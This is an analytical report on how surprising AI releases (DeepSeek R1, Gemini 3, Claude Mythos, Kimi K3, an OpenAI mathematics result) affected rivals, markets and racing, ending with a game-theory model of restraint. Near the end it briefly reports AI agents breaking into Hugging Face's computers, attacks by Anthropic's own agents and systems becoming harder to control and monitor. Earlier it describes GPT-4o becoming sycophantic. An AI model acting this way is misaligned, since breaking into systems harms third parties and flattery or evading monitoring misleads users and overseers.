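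A simple calculation shows that the cost is plausible, though many people thought it too low even for the final run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives $6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Epoch AI puts an H800's maximum speed at $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, so 2.664 million GPU-hours would have allowed about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$. DeepSeek needed 23 percent of that theoretical capacity. Epoch AI called this unspectacular and thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

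A second calculation also comes close to DeepSeek's figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training compute to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the reported 2.8 million. Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own account of how much text it used, which outsiders can't verify.

DeepSeek's total spending as a company is less certain. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that number. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates of V3's full cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

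OpenAI raised another doubt on 29 January, when it suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models, that is, trained its own model on their answers. If so, OpenAI had paid for some of what R1 learned, and a count of DeepSeek's GPU-hours would leave out that expense. A White House adviser said there was substantial evidence of distillation, but Mercer and colleagues had seen no confirmation when they wrote in early February.

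DeepSeek's prices were a separate surprise. Through its API, R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. S&P Global puts o1's prices at $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. Customers could see this difference on their bills, but it is weak evidence of what the models cost to run. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's small ones. If so, OpenAI could already have charged much less for o1, and R1 mainly took away OpenAI's power to charge more.

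### Was the cost on trend?

In his essay, written in the days after the market fell, Amodei argued in four steps that V3's cost should not have surprised anyone.

Amodei began with the scaling curve. A company that spends more on training gets a better model, fairly predictably. In his illustration, a $10 million model might solve 40 percent of important coding tasks, and a $100 million model 60 percent. He added that researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls. He guessed that it was falling by a factor of about 4 each year.

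In the third step, Amodei compared V3 with its American rivals. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, for "a few $10M's". At the usual rate of progress, a model of the same quality should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by a margin equal to a factor of 2 in training cost. Multiplying 4 by 2, he concluded that V3 would be on trend if it had cost about 8 times less than the American models. In his view, DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older, at a cost that the trend predicted.

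The factor of 8 slightly overstates the expected saving, which helps Amodei's case. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, not at the end of January, and by Amodei's dates the two training runs were 7 to 10 months apart. A yearly factor of 4 gives $4^{7/12} \approx 2.2$ for seven months and $4^{10/12} \approx 3.2$ for ten. Doubling these gives an expected saving of about 4.5 to 6.3 times. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is on trend. If it cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper and clearly ahead of the trend. Amodei declined to give the exact cost, so outsiders cannot determine whether V3 beat the trend.

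He also had a stake in the matter, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had publicly called for stricter controls on chip exports to China a few weeks earlier. Those controls would have been pointless if DeepSeek had found a way to do without large numbers of chips, but his essay concluded that they were more important than ever. People without that stake reached similar conclusions about the technology. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. Mercer and colleagues noted that many papers on mixtures of experts had appeared in 2024, so V3's architecture wasn't unexpected.

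Investors may have been comparing V3's cost with much larger figures. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million to train GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These are 14 to 34 times V3's cost. Others compared the $6 million, which covers a single training run, with the billions that American companies spend in total. Anyone who made either comparison would be astonished by a figure that Anthropic's engineers found unremarkable.

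Amodei's calculation concerns V3, so it doesn't settle whether R1 was a capability surprise. He considered R1 less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, found it strange that he never mentioned R1-Zero. The commenter quoted the team behind the ARC benchmark, who thought R1-Zero was significantly more important than R1. The commenter also wondered whether the big laboratories had already known that R1-Zero's kind of training would work.

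Anthropic and other AI companies probably already knew much of what R1-Zero showed. Amodei says that Anthropic and many others had also found that reinforcement learning greatly improved reasoning, but he doesn't say whether they had tried it without any human examples. R1-Zero was plainly news to researchers outside those companies, because DeepSeek had published a working method for something that OpenAI kept to itself. The replication in Hong Kong within five days of R1's release suggests how useful the published method was. According to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), R1 was the first publicly released model to match OpenAI's in reasoning, but fear that cheap Chinese models would turn AI into a commodity overshadowed this.

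### Who built it, and who could use it

If the cost was roughly on trend, two things could still have surprised people. One was that a Chinese company reached it first. Amodei acknowledged that this had never happened before and was geopolitically significant. In this report's terms, it was a capability surprise about a laboratory, because many people had assumed that Chinese developers were further behind. S&P Global objected that talk of a sudden shift in leadership ignored years of accelerating research in China. Patel and colleagues made the same complaint about the hype. The complaint again implies that people who had been paying attention had less reason to be surprised.

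R1's Chinese origin does not explain the fall in chip shares. A chip is worth as much to a Chinese buyer as to an American one, and export controls limited how many Nvidia could sell in China. When another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released the strong but not especially cheap Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell much less than they had after R1.

The other possible surprise was that R1 was free to download, under a licence that let anyone modify it and sell services based on it. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights, so its policy was known, but nobody had yet released the weights of a reasoning model this good. OpenAI had shown o1-preview in September 2024, and four months later its rivals could study, copy and run a comparable model. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train six smaller models, some small enough to run on a personal computer. By September 2025, people had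 downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to Scientific American.

R1's weights were public, so other firms could run the model themselves and test whether its low price was sustainable. This made it harder for rivals to dismiss the price as a temporary subsidy.

Part of R1's popularity came from its interface rather than its cost, openness or origin. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention largely because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, which he pointed out was an interface choice. ChatGPT had likewise won its users by presenting an existing ability in a more appealing form. The excitement about R1 soon faded, at least on the social network Bluesky. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted posts there about five families of AI models between January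 2025 and August 2026. R1's launch produced the highest peak of the period, after which discussion of DeepSeek fell to a low level and stayed there.

### What companies and governments did

Mercer and colleagues say that OpenAI had cut its prices twice within days, but they give no source. They also report that OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January "in response". The dates fit, but OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024 and planned to launch it around the end of January, so DeepSeek can't have been the reason for building it and probably changed the launch date little, if at all. DeepSeek may have affected the model's price or how generous the free version was.

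OpenAI followed on 2 February with Deep Research, a tool that carries out long online investigations. Some people had predicted that R1 would force the company to rush its next release, but Mercer and colleagues thought it was too early to tell. For o3-mini, they mention a safety method in which the model reviews internal policies as it reasons. Neither release is evidence that OpenAI shortened any tests. Price cuts are ordinary competition, and none of these responses counts as racing without a sign of reduced safety work.

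The clearest change in strategy came on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of reasoning models with open weights. Taboga lists it with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as evidence that American companies responded to open competition by releasing open models. The case is strongest for OpenAI, which had kept the weights of its leading language models private for years. Google had been publishing Gemma models since early 2024, so R1 can't have prompted that decision. OpenAI may also have had other reasons, since it released GPT-OSS six months after R1.

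Governments reacted mainly to DeepSeek's Chinese origin. On the day the market fell, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025). He was encouraging them to compete harder but did not order any action. The US Navy banned the app on security and ethical grounds, and Italy banned it nationwide while the country's privacy regulator investigated how the app handled personal data. Australia prohibited DeepSeek's products on federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July.

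These bans protected data but did little to speed up or slow down AI development. Export controls could affect its pace much more, and both supporters and critics of the controls cited R1. Some observers thought the controls had backfired by pushing DeepSeek to become more efficient. Amodei disagreed. He guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. He thought this did not leave DeepSeek much more constrained than they were, so scarcity had not been the main reason for its innovations. He added that China would need millions of chips for the systems he expected in 2026 or 2027.

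### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

The world's demand for chips rose over the next year and a half, whereas the investors who sold Nvidia's shares had expected it to fall because each unit of AI would need fewer chips. Taboga estimates how many tokens passed each week through OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs customers' requests to many models. The table gives his figures in trillions of tokens and shows how much went to closed models from four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI).

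| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use on OpenRouter grew about 109-fold in 18 months. The American companies' closed models lost most of their share, but their use still grew 39-fold. A year after R1, their share had hardly changed, and nearly all of the loss came in the first seven months of 2026. R1 may have helped lead to the cheaper models that took over, but it didn't displace the American models alone. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so its figures probably overstate how quickly other customers moved.

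Nvidia's sales also grew, by Taboga's figures, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later. He explains this with the Jevons effect, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Using a resource more efficiently lowers the price of what it produces, and people may buy so much more of that product that total use of the resource rises.

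Whether that happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Let $c$ be the chip time needed per token, and suppose that the price of a token is proportional to it. If the number of tokens people buy is proportional to $c^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, then total chip time is proportional to

$$c \times c^{-\varepsilon} = c^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If chip time per token falls to a tenth and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, people buy about 3.2 times as many tokens, and demand for chips falls by 68 percent. If $\varepsilon = 1.5$, they buy about 32 times as many, and demand for chips more than triples. The investors who sold were implicitly betting that $\varepsilon$ was below 1.

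R1's low price supported their case less than this calculation suggests. If Epoch AI is right that most of the price difference between R1 and o1 came from profit margins, an R1 token didn't need much less chip time than an o1 token. A lower margin makes tokens cheaper but doesn't reduce the chip time each one needs, so every extra token that people buy adds to the demand for chips. Reasoning models also produce far more tokens per answer than ordinary chatbots. Amodei thought R1 was clearly not bad news for Nvidia and called the fall in its shares "baffling".

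The growth is consistent with the Jevons effect but doesn't measure it, because models also improved and companies began using them as agents, which consume many tokens on long tasks. Both changes would have raised demand for chips even if prices had stayed the same. Much of Nvidia's revenue also comes from chips for training, where falling costs affect demand differently.

Amodei argued that companies don't pocket the savings from cheaper training. If a new method lets a company build a $100 million model for $50 million, the company will usually spend the $100 million anyway and get a better model. He expected American and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions. On this account, the efficiency gains that frightened chip investors would speed up progress at the frontier. They would also let more companies get close to the frontier, so any agreement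 to hold back would need more signatories.

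## Four later cases: Gemini 3, Claude Mythos, Kimi K3 and a rumour about mathematics

When Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, it took a clear lead on several benchmarks, and about two weeks later OpenAI declared an emergency. Neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek-R1 had given its developer a clear lead in capability. Three cases from 2026 combine capability and adoption news in other ways. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so few people could use it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, sold Kimi K3 at close to the usual price of a frontier model. In September, OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on famous mathematics problems after hearing a rumour about a rival.

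### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google put Gemini 3 into many of its products, including its search engine, on the day it was released. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, credits the model's reputation partly to strong results in mathematics, code and tasks that combine text with other media. Gemini 3 also passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people put the same question to two models and choose the answer they prefer.

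Engineers at rival companies learned from Google that part of the improvement came from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. Many people in the industry had thought that pre-training would yield little further improvement. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, also report rumours that many of OpenAI's own large pre-training runs that year had produced nothing better than its earlier models. Altman later conceded to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind "specifically on pretraining in research", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Gemini 3 was therefore a capability surprise for OpenAI's researchers, and an uncomfortable one if Google had succeeded with a method that was failing for them.

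The Gemini app had meanwhile grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Google hadn't yet released Gemini 3, so the model can't have caused this growth, though press accounts usually mention the two together. A likelier cause is Nano Banana, an image generator that went viral in August and briefly took the Gemini app past ChatGPT in the app store. ChatGPT was still much bigger, with more than 800 million weekly users. Similarweb's preliminary figures for November were 5.8 billion visits for ChatGPT and 1.4 billion for Gemini, but Gemini's visits had risen by 14.3 percent in a month while ChatGPT's had slipped.

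The two kinds of news arrived at different times, so OpenAI's reactions to them can be partly separated. The company grades its internal alerts yellow, orange and red. In October, after Nano Banana's success, executives declared a "code orange" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's growth, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Altman raised the alert to red on 1 December, after Gemini 3. The red alert seems to have required the capability surprise, since the adoption surprise had led only to orange.

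That inference has weaknesses. ChatGPT's traffic fell in November, so Altman had fresh adoption news as well. He also had worries unrelated to Google's model, since Anthropic was winning business customers and OpenAI had signed commitments worth up to $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips, which it could pay for only if it kept growing. Kahn and colleagues also report that OpenAI had declared earlier red alerts over DeepSeek and Claude, so a rival did not have to be at the very front to trigger one.

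### What OpenAI postponed and what it put first

Altman told employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". OpenAI didn't publish the memo, but several news organisations obtained its contents or spoke to people who knew them, and their accounts largely agree. Jacobs, in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, reports that Altman delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The Journal also reported an eight-week pause for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. He encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT teams and set up a daily call for the people leading the work.

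Most of these choices make sense as a response to adoption news. A faster, more personal chatbot keeps its users but doesn't help anyone catch up in pre-training. The delay to advertising fits too, since OpenAI was giving up new revenue to protect its audience. The Journal described a long dispute inside the company between product executives, who wanted more resources for ChatGPT, and researchers, who cared more about progress towards AGI. By its account, Altman had sided with the product executives.

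Other parts of the response were about capability. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a Fortune (2025) conference that a big part of the code red was to "push on the rate at which we see improvement" in the models. Altman also promised a new reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. A former researcher told Kahn and colleagues that the company couldn't treat the two problems separately, because they thought OpenAI's API business would collapse if Google overtook it in raw performance. After ChatGPT's launch, rivals could treat its user numbers as a sign of who would soon have the best model, whereas in December 2025 OpenAI could treat a rival's better model as a sign that users might follow.

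LM Arena makes the distinction even harder to draw. Altman wrote that the first priority was "better use of user signals", and gave the top place on LM Arena as an example of what OpenAI should achieve. ChatGPT collects these signals by showing some users two answers and recording which they prefer, millions of times a day. OpenAI then trains the model towards the preferred answers. When OpenAI did this heavily with early versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, where visitors compare answers in much the same way. A model can therefore rank high on LM Arena because people like its answers, even if it is no more capable, so Gemini 3's lead there is weaker evidence of a capability surprise than its results in mathematics and code.

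The code red came closest to racing in its reliance on user signals. Some employees had warned earlier that relying on them too much could make a model unsafe. GPT-4o became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, and some users who talked to it for long periods became delusional or manic. Families sued the company. OpenAI says it is not settled how far AI causes such illness, but in the spring of 2025 it had declared a separate code orange over sycophancy. Altman was now asking staff to rely more on the same kind of training because a rival was catching up. OpenAI replied that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not dominate, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company chose a method with known risks under competitive pressure, and outsiders can't tell whether the new safeguards were good enough.

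### Did GPT-5.2 come early?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge's sources said OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it up to the 9th, as Sun (2025) relays. The Journal's sources said executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn reckoned that the company must have finished it before Altman declared the code red.

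These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI could have finished the model in November and still released it a week or two sooner than planned. In that case, Gemini 3 affected the launch date of GPT-5.2 but not the decision to build it, much as R1 could have affected only the timing or price of o3-mini. The employees who objected reportedly wanted a better model, and nobody has reported that they asked for more safety tests. Simo said that GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessors on nearly every measure, including how it handled users in mental distress. There is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI rushed the release, but little that it reduced safety work.

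GPT-5.2 restored OpenAI's lead on some tests. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 38.8 percent for GPT-5, which was released four months before GPT-5.2.

OpenAI spent the winter defending ChatGPT against Google, but lost its commercial lead to Anthropic. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* reports that Altman had staked the company's growth on ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic found a bigger market selling Claude Code, a programming tool, to software developers and their employers. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to figures eWeek takes from TIME.

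### Claude Mythos Preview: a capability few could use

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited who could use it. In principle this is the most useful case for separating capability from adoption. Like the "advanced model" among the invented releases, Mythos has unexpectedly high capability and few users. A rival would lose few customers to it and so would have little reason to rush out a product, though it might well put more into its next frontier model. Because access is restricted, rivals also can't rent the model and test it, so they have to rely on what Anthropic and its chosen users tell them.

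The claim that Mythos hurried OpenAI rests largely on a guess. In May, OpenAI used an unreleased model to disprove an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus repeats the writer Cal Newport's remark that many people assumed this model was OpenAI's response to Mythos. Newport gave no source for the assumption, and it concerned OpenAI's motives, which outsiders couldn't observe.

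The dates count against the strong version of it. If GPT-5.2 took many months to build, OpenAI can hardly have started a comparably large model in April and had it proving theorems in May. Mythos could have influenced when OpenAI chose to show the model, or what to show. But OpenAI had already had reason to improve its pre-training since Gemini 3, five months before Mythos.

Claude Code's sales also make it harder to isolate Mythos's effect on OpenAI. By the summer, OpenAI had released several models for coding and other professional work, put its president in charge of its products, and begun offering business customers volume discounts. These were sensible responses to a rival's sales, and OpenAI would have had reason to make them even if Mythos had never existed. Showing that Mythos sped up OpenAI would require something like the December memo, a dated decision that names the rival's model.

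Governments care more about security than about user numbers, so even a restricted model would probably alarm them. This is only a prediction, and it would need the same kind of dated decision to support it.

### Kimi K3: another supplier at the same price

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. That put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8.

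K3's price advantage was smaller than R1's, whose tokens had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1's. K3's output tokens cost $15 per million, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 produced about 130 million of them across the index's tests, compared with 63 million for the median model. By Taboga's figures, running all the tests on K3 cost $2,437, which was 29 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 percent less than Claude Fable 5, but nearly four times as much as xAI's somewhat weaker Grok 4.5. K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared.

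Share prices fell anyway. The table gives Taboga's figures for the two Chinese releases. The R1 column covers 24 to 27 January 2025, and the K3 column covers 15 to 17 July 2026.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
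| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the losses. After K3, Alphabet and Meta both lost more than Nvidia, and Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that compete directly with Moonshot, lost the most.

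Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned. R1 seemed to be news about production costs, whereas K3 showed that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at the going price. The new competition most threatened companies selling similar models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model on the index until K3, and MiniMax had the only open model that accepted both images and video.

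Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, and their shares barely fell or even rose. Taboga points out that these companies can earn money from AI through other businesses, such as cloud computing, phones or large customer bases. Customers usually buy a working service, which includes software around the model, enough chips to run it and somebody to hold responsible when it fails, and published weights provide none of these. Cheaper models can even benefit a company that already has these other parts, but not one that sells little besides a model.

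His explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Taboga has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, so his table doesn't show whether such companies would have fallen just as far after R1. Alphabet still lost 6.5 percent, even though it has more distribution than almost any other company. The R1 column also covers only one day of trading, while the K3 column covers two.

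Taboga warns that other news confounds both periods. Besides the usual earnings reports, in July 2026 investors were reassessing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. These events could have added to the effect of K3 or hidden part of it, so the falls don't set an upper limit on the effect of the release. One headline in his references attributes a $3.3 trillion fall in chip stocks to K3, which isn't justified given the other news.

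Investors had taken a week to respond to R1, until its app became popular, but they responded to K3 at once, before anyone could have known how many people would use it. Early usage figures therefore can't have caused whatever part of the July fall was due to K3.

### What K3 told developers, and what they did

For American laboratories, K3 was mainly a capability surprise about Moonshot, because the frontier had not moved. How much it should have worried them depends on how Moonshot achieved K3's capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of extracting answers from Claude on an industrial scale through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 3.4 million queries to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and agentic reasoning (working through tasks with many steps). K3 later did best in the same areas.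 Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on such data, and no court or other body has ruled on the accusation.

If K3 owed its strength to Claude's answers, it would show that Moonshot could follow the leaders and leave open whether it could overtake them. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying would be enough. A model that imitates another learns what to do in the situations that the original gets into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation it has no examples for. If the chance of such a departure is $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in a task of $T$ steps is

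$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 10 percent for a task of 10 steps and 63 percent for one of 100. K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test built from long office projects, where pure imitation should do badly. That suggests Moonshot has some skill of its own but doesn't prove it, because Taboga also thinks that copying can bring benchmark scores close to the original's even when the copy recovers poorly from its mistakes.

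A few days after K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index, and Google released models including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators have speculated that American laboratories hold finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga finds that the sequence fits this idea but no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic can't have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so K3 could at most have affected the release date, and Taboga reports no sign that the company cut safety work to release the model sooner.

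Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Demand had evidently exceeded what the company had prepared for, which makes K3 an adoption surprise for its own developer. The pause reassured rivals, because a competitor with an excellent model but too few chips can't take many of their users, at least until other firms offer the model using its published weights.

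### A rumour about mathematics

In early September 2026, researchers at OpenAI were celebrating because an internal model had apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, reports that the company began the experiment after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already done the same. It also reports that people inside OpenAI regarded the result as a victory in a commercial race.

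The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where, under the equations, the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model produced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a timeline of the work. The company had been training a new model since 28 August and noticed that it did unusually well in mathematics. On Tuesday 1 September, researchers heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on every Millennium problem still open and on some easier problems. The agents were copies of the model that could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and exchange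 messages. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

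The rumour was wrong. It came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI spent the week trying to match a result that its rivals didn't have, and learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted the pair intending to credit them with getting there first. Buckmaster later asked whether OpenAI had benefited from his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

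A rumour is a surprise that the audience only partly believes. Suppose the audience expected a quantity to be $E$, a rumour puts it at $r$, and the audience gives the rumour a probability $p$ of being true. If it otherwise keeps its old expectation, the new one is

$$E + p\,(r - E).$$

Suppose someone expected Anthropic to have solved no Millennium problems, then heard a rumour that it had solved two and gave the rumour a 25 percent chance of being true. Their expected number of solved problems would rise from zero to half. That is a small shift, but OpenAI could respond to it cheaply. Its executives said the response cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* cites an estimate that a customer would pay about $15 million for the same run. With annual revenue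 of about $40 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in a little over three hours. A company with a strong new model could afford to act on news that it thought was probably false.

The rumour's effect is less certain than the headlines imply. Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it tried its model on these problems only after hearing about Anthropic. But OpenAI's paper gives the model's sudden improvement as a second reason. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on hard mathematics before long, so the rumour may have determined the week and the choice of problems more than the decision to try.

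The effort also wasn't racing in the sense used here. OpenAI ran tests on a model it was already training, and it says it kept the monitoring and isolation it uses for all its frontier evaluations. No one has shown that it trained the model faster or dropped any safety work to win. The episode does show that a developer may need very little information before it reacts. OpenAI committed thousands of agents within days, without a benchmark score, price or usage figure from Anthropic.

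The announcement on 8 September was startling news about AI capability, and prominent calls for restraint followed it. The same day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger that AI might destroy humanity. By that Saturday, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed that development should slow down. The proof should not be credited with this agreement, because the executives had also just learned how badly some of their systems had behaved. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) starts the sequence with the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when OpenAI admitted that it was finding its systems harder to control and monitor, and calls Coxon's resignation the turning point. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face's computers, and Anthropic had disclosed attacks by its own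 agents.

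## How news changes the choice between racing and pacing

In September 2026, AI executives agreed that development should slow down, but any company that slowed down alone risked falling behind the others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a law requiring it. The answer depends on a few quantities, such as how dangerous the technology is and how much more a better model earns. A rival's release can change what a company believes about these quantities, so the analysis helps identify which news should make restraint harder.

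### Two companies and a safety level

At every moment, each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (top speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call racing). Its capability $A$ is the total progress it has made. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1, and the point they have reached is the safety level. Companies can't change $g$, so racing in the model doesn't involve cutting safety work.

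A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company is above the safety level, and it then occurs at a hazard rate of $\lambda$ per unit of time. This rate is constant in the simplest version of the model, but in the full model it can rise with the distance above the safety level. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever company caused it.

Until then, company $i$ with rival $j$ earns profit at the rate

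$$\exp(\alpha A_i - \beta A_j),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much a company's own capability raises its profit and $\beta$ how much its rival's capability lowers it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a gain of 0.1 in a company's capability raises its profit by about 22 percent, and the same gain by its rival lowers it by about 10 percent. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate $r$.

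The examples below start from $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$, $r = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. The first four values come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and none of them is an empirical estimate. The model has no natural unit of time, but if one unit is ten years, the companies discount profits at 30 percent a year and face a hazard of 6 percent a year whenever they are above the safety level.

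### Where lasting restraint fails

Suppose both companies are exactly at the safety level. They could pace forever, each advancing at speed $g$. They would then face no danger, and their profits would grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$. Per unit of current profit, each company would be worth

$$P = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,e^{g(\alpha-\beta)t}\,dt = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If they both raced forever, their profits would grow faster, at the rate $\alpha-\beta$, but they would go above the safety level at once. The chance of surviving to time $t$ would be $e^{-\lambda t}$, which works like extra discounting:

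$$R = \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is worth more if it has the smaller denominator, that is, if $r-g(\alpha-\beta) < r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)$. The discount rate cancels, leaving

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

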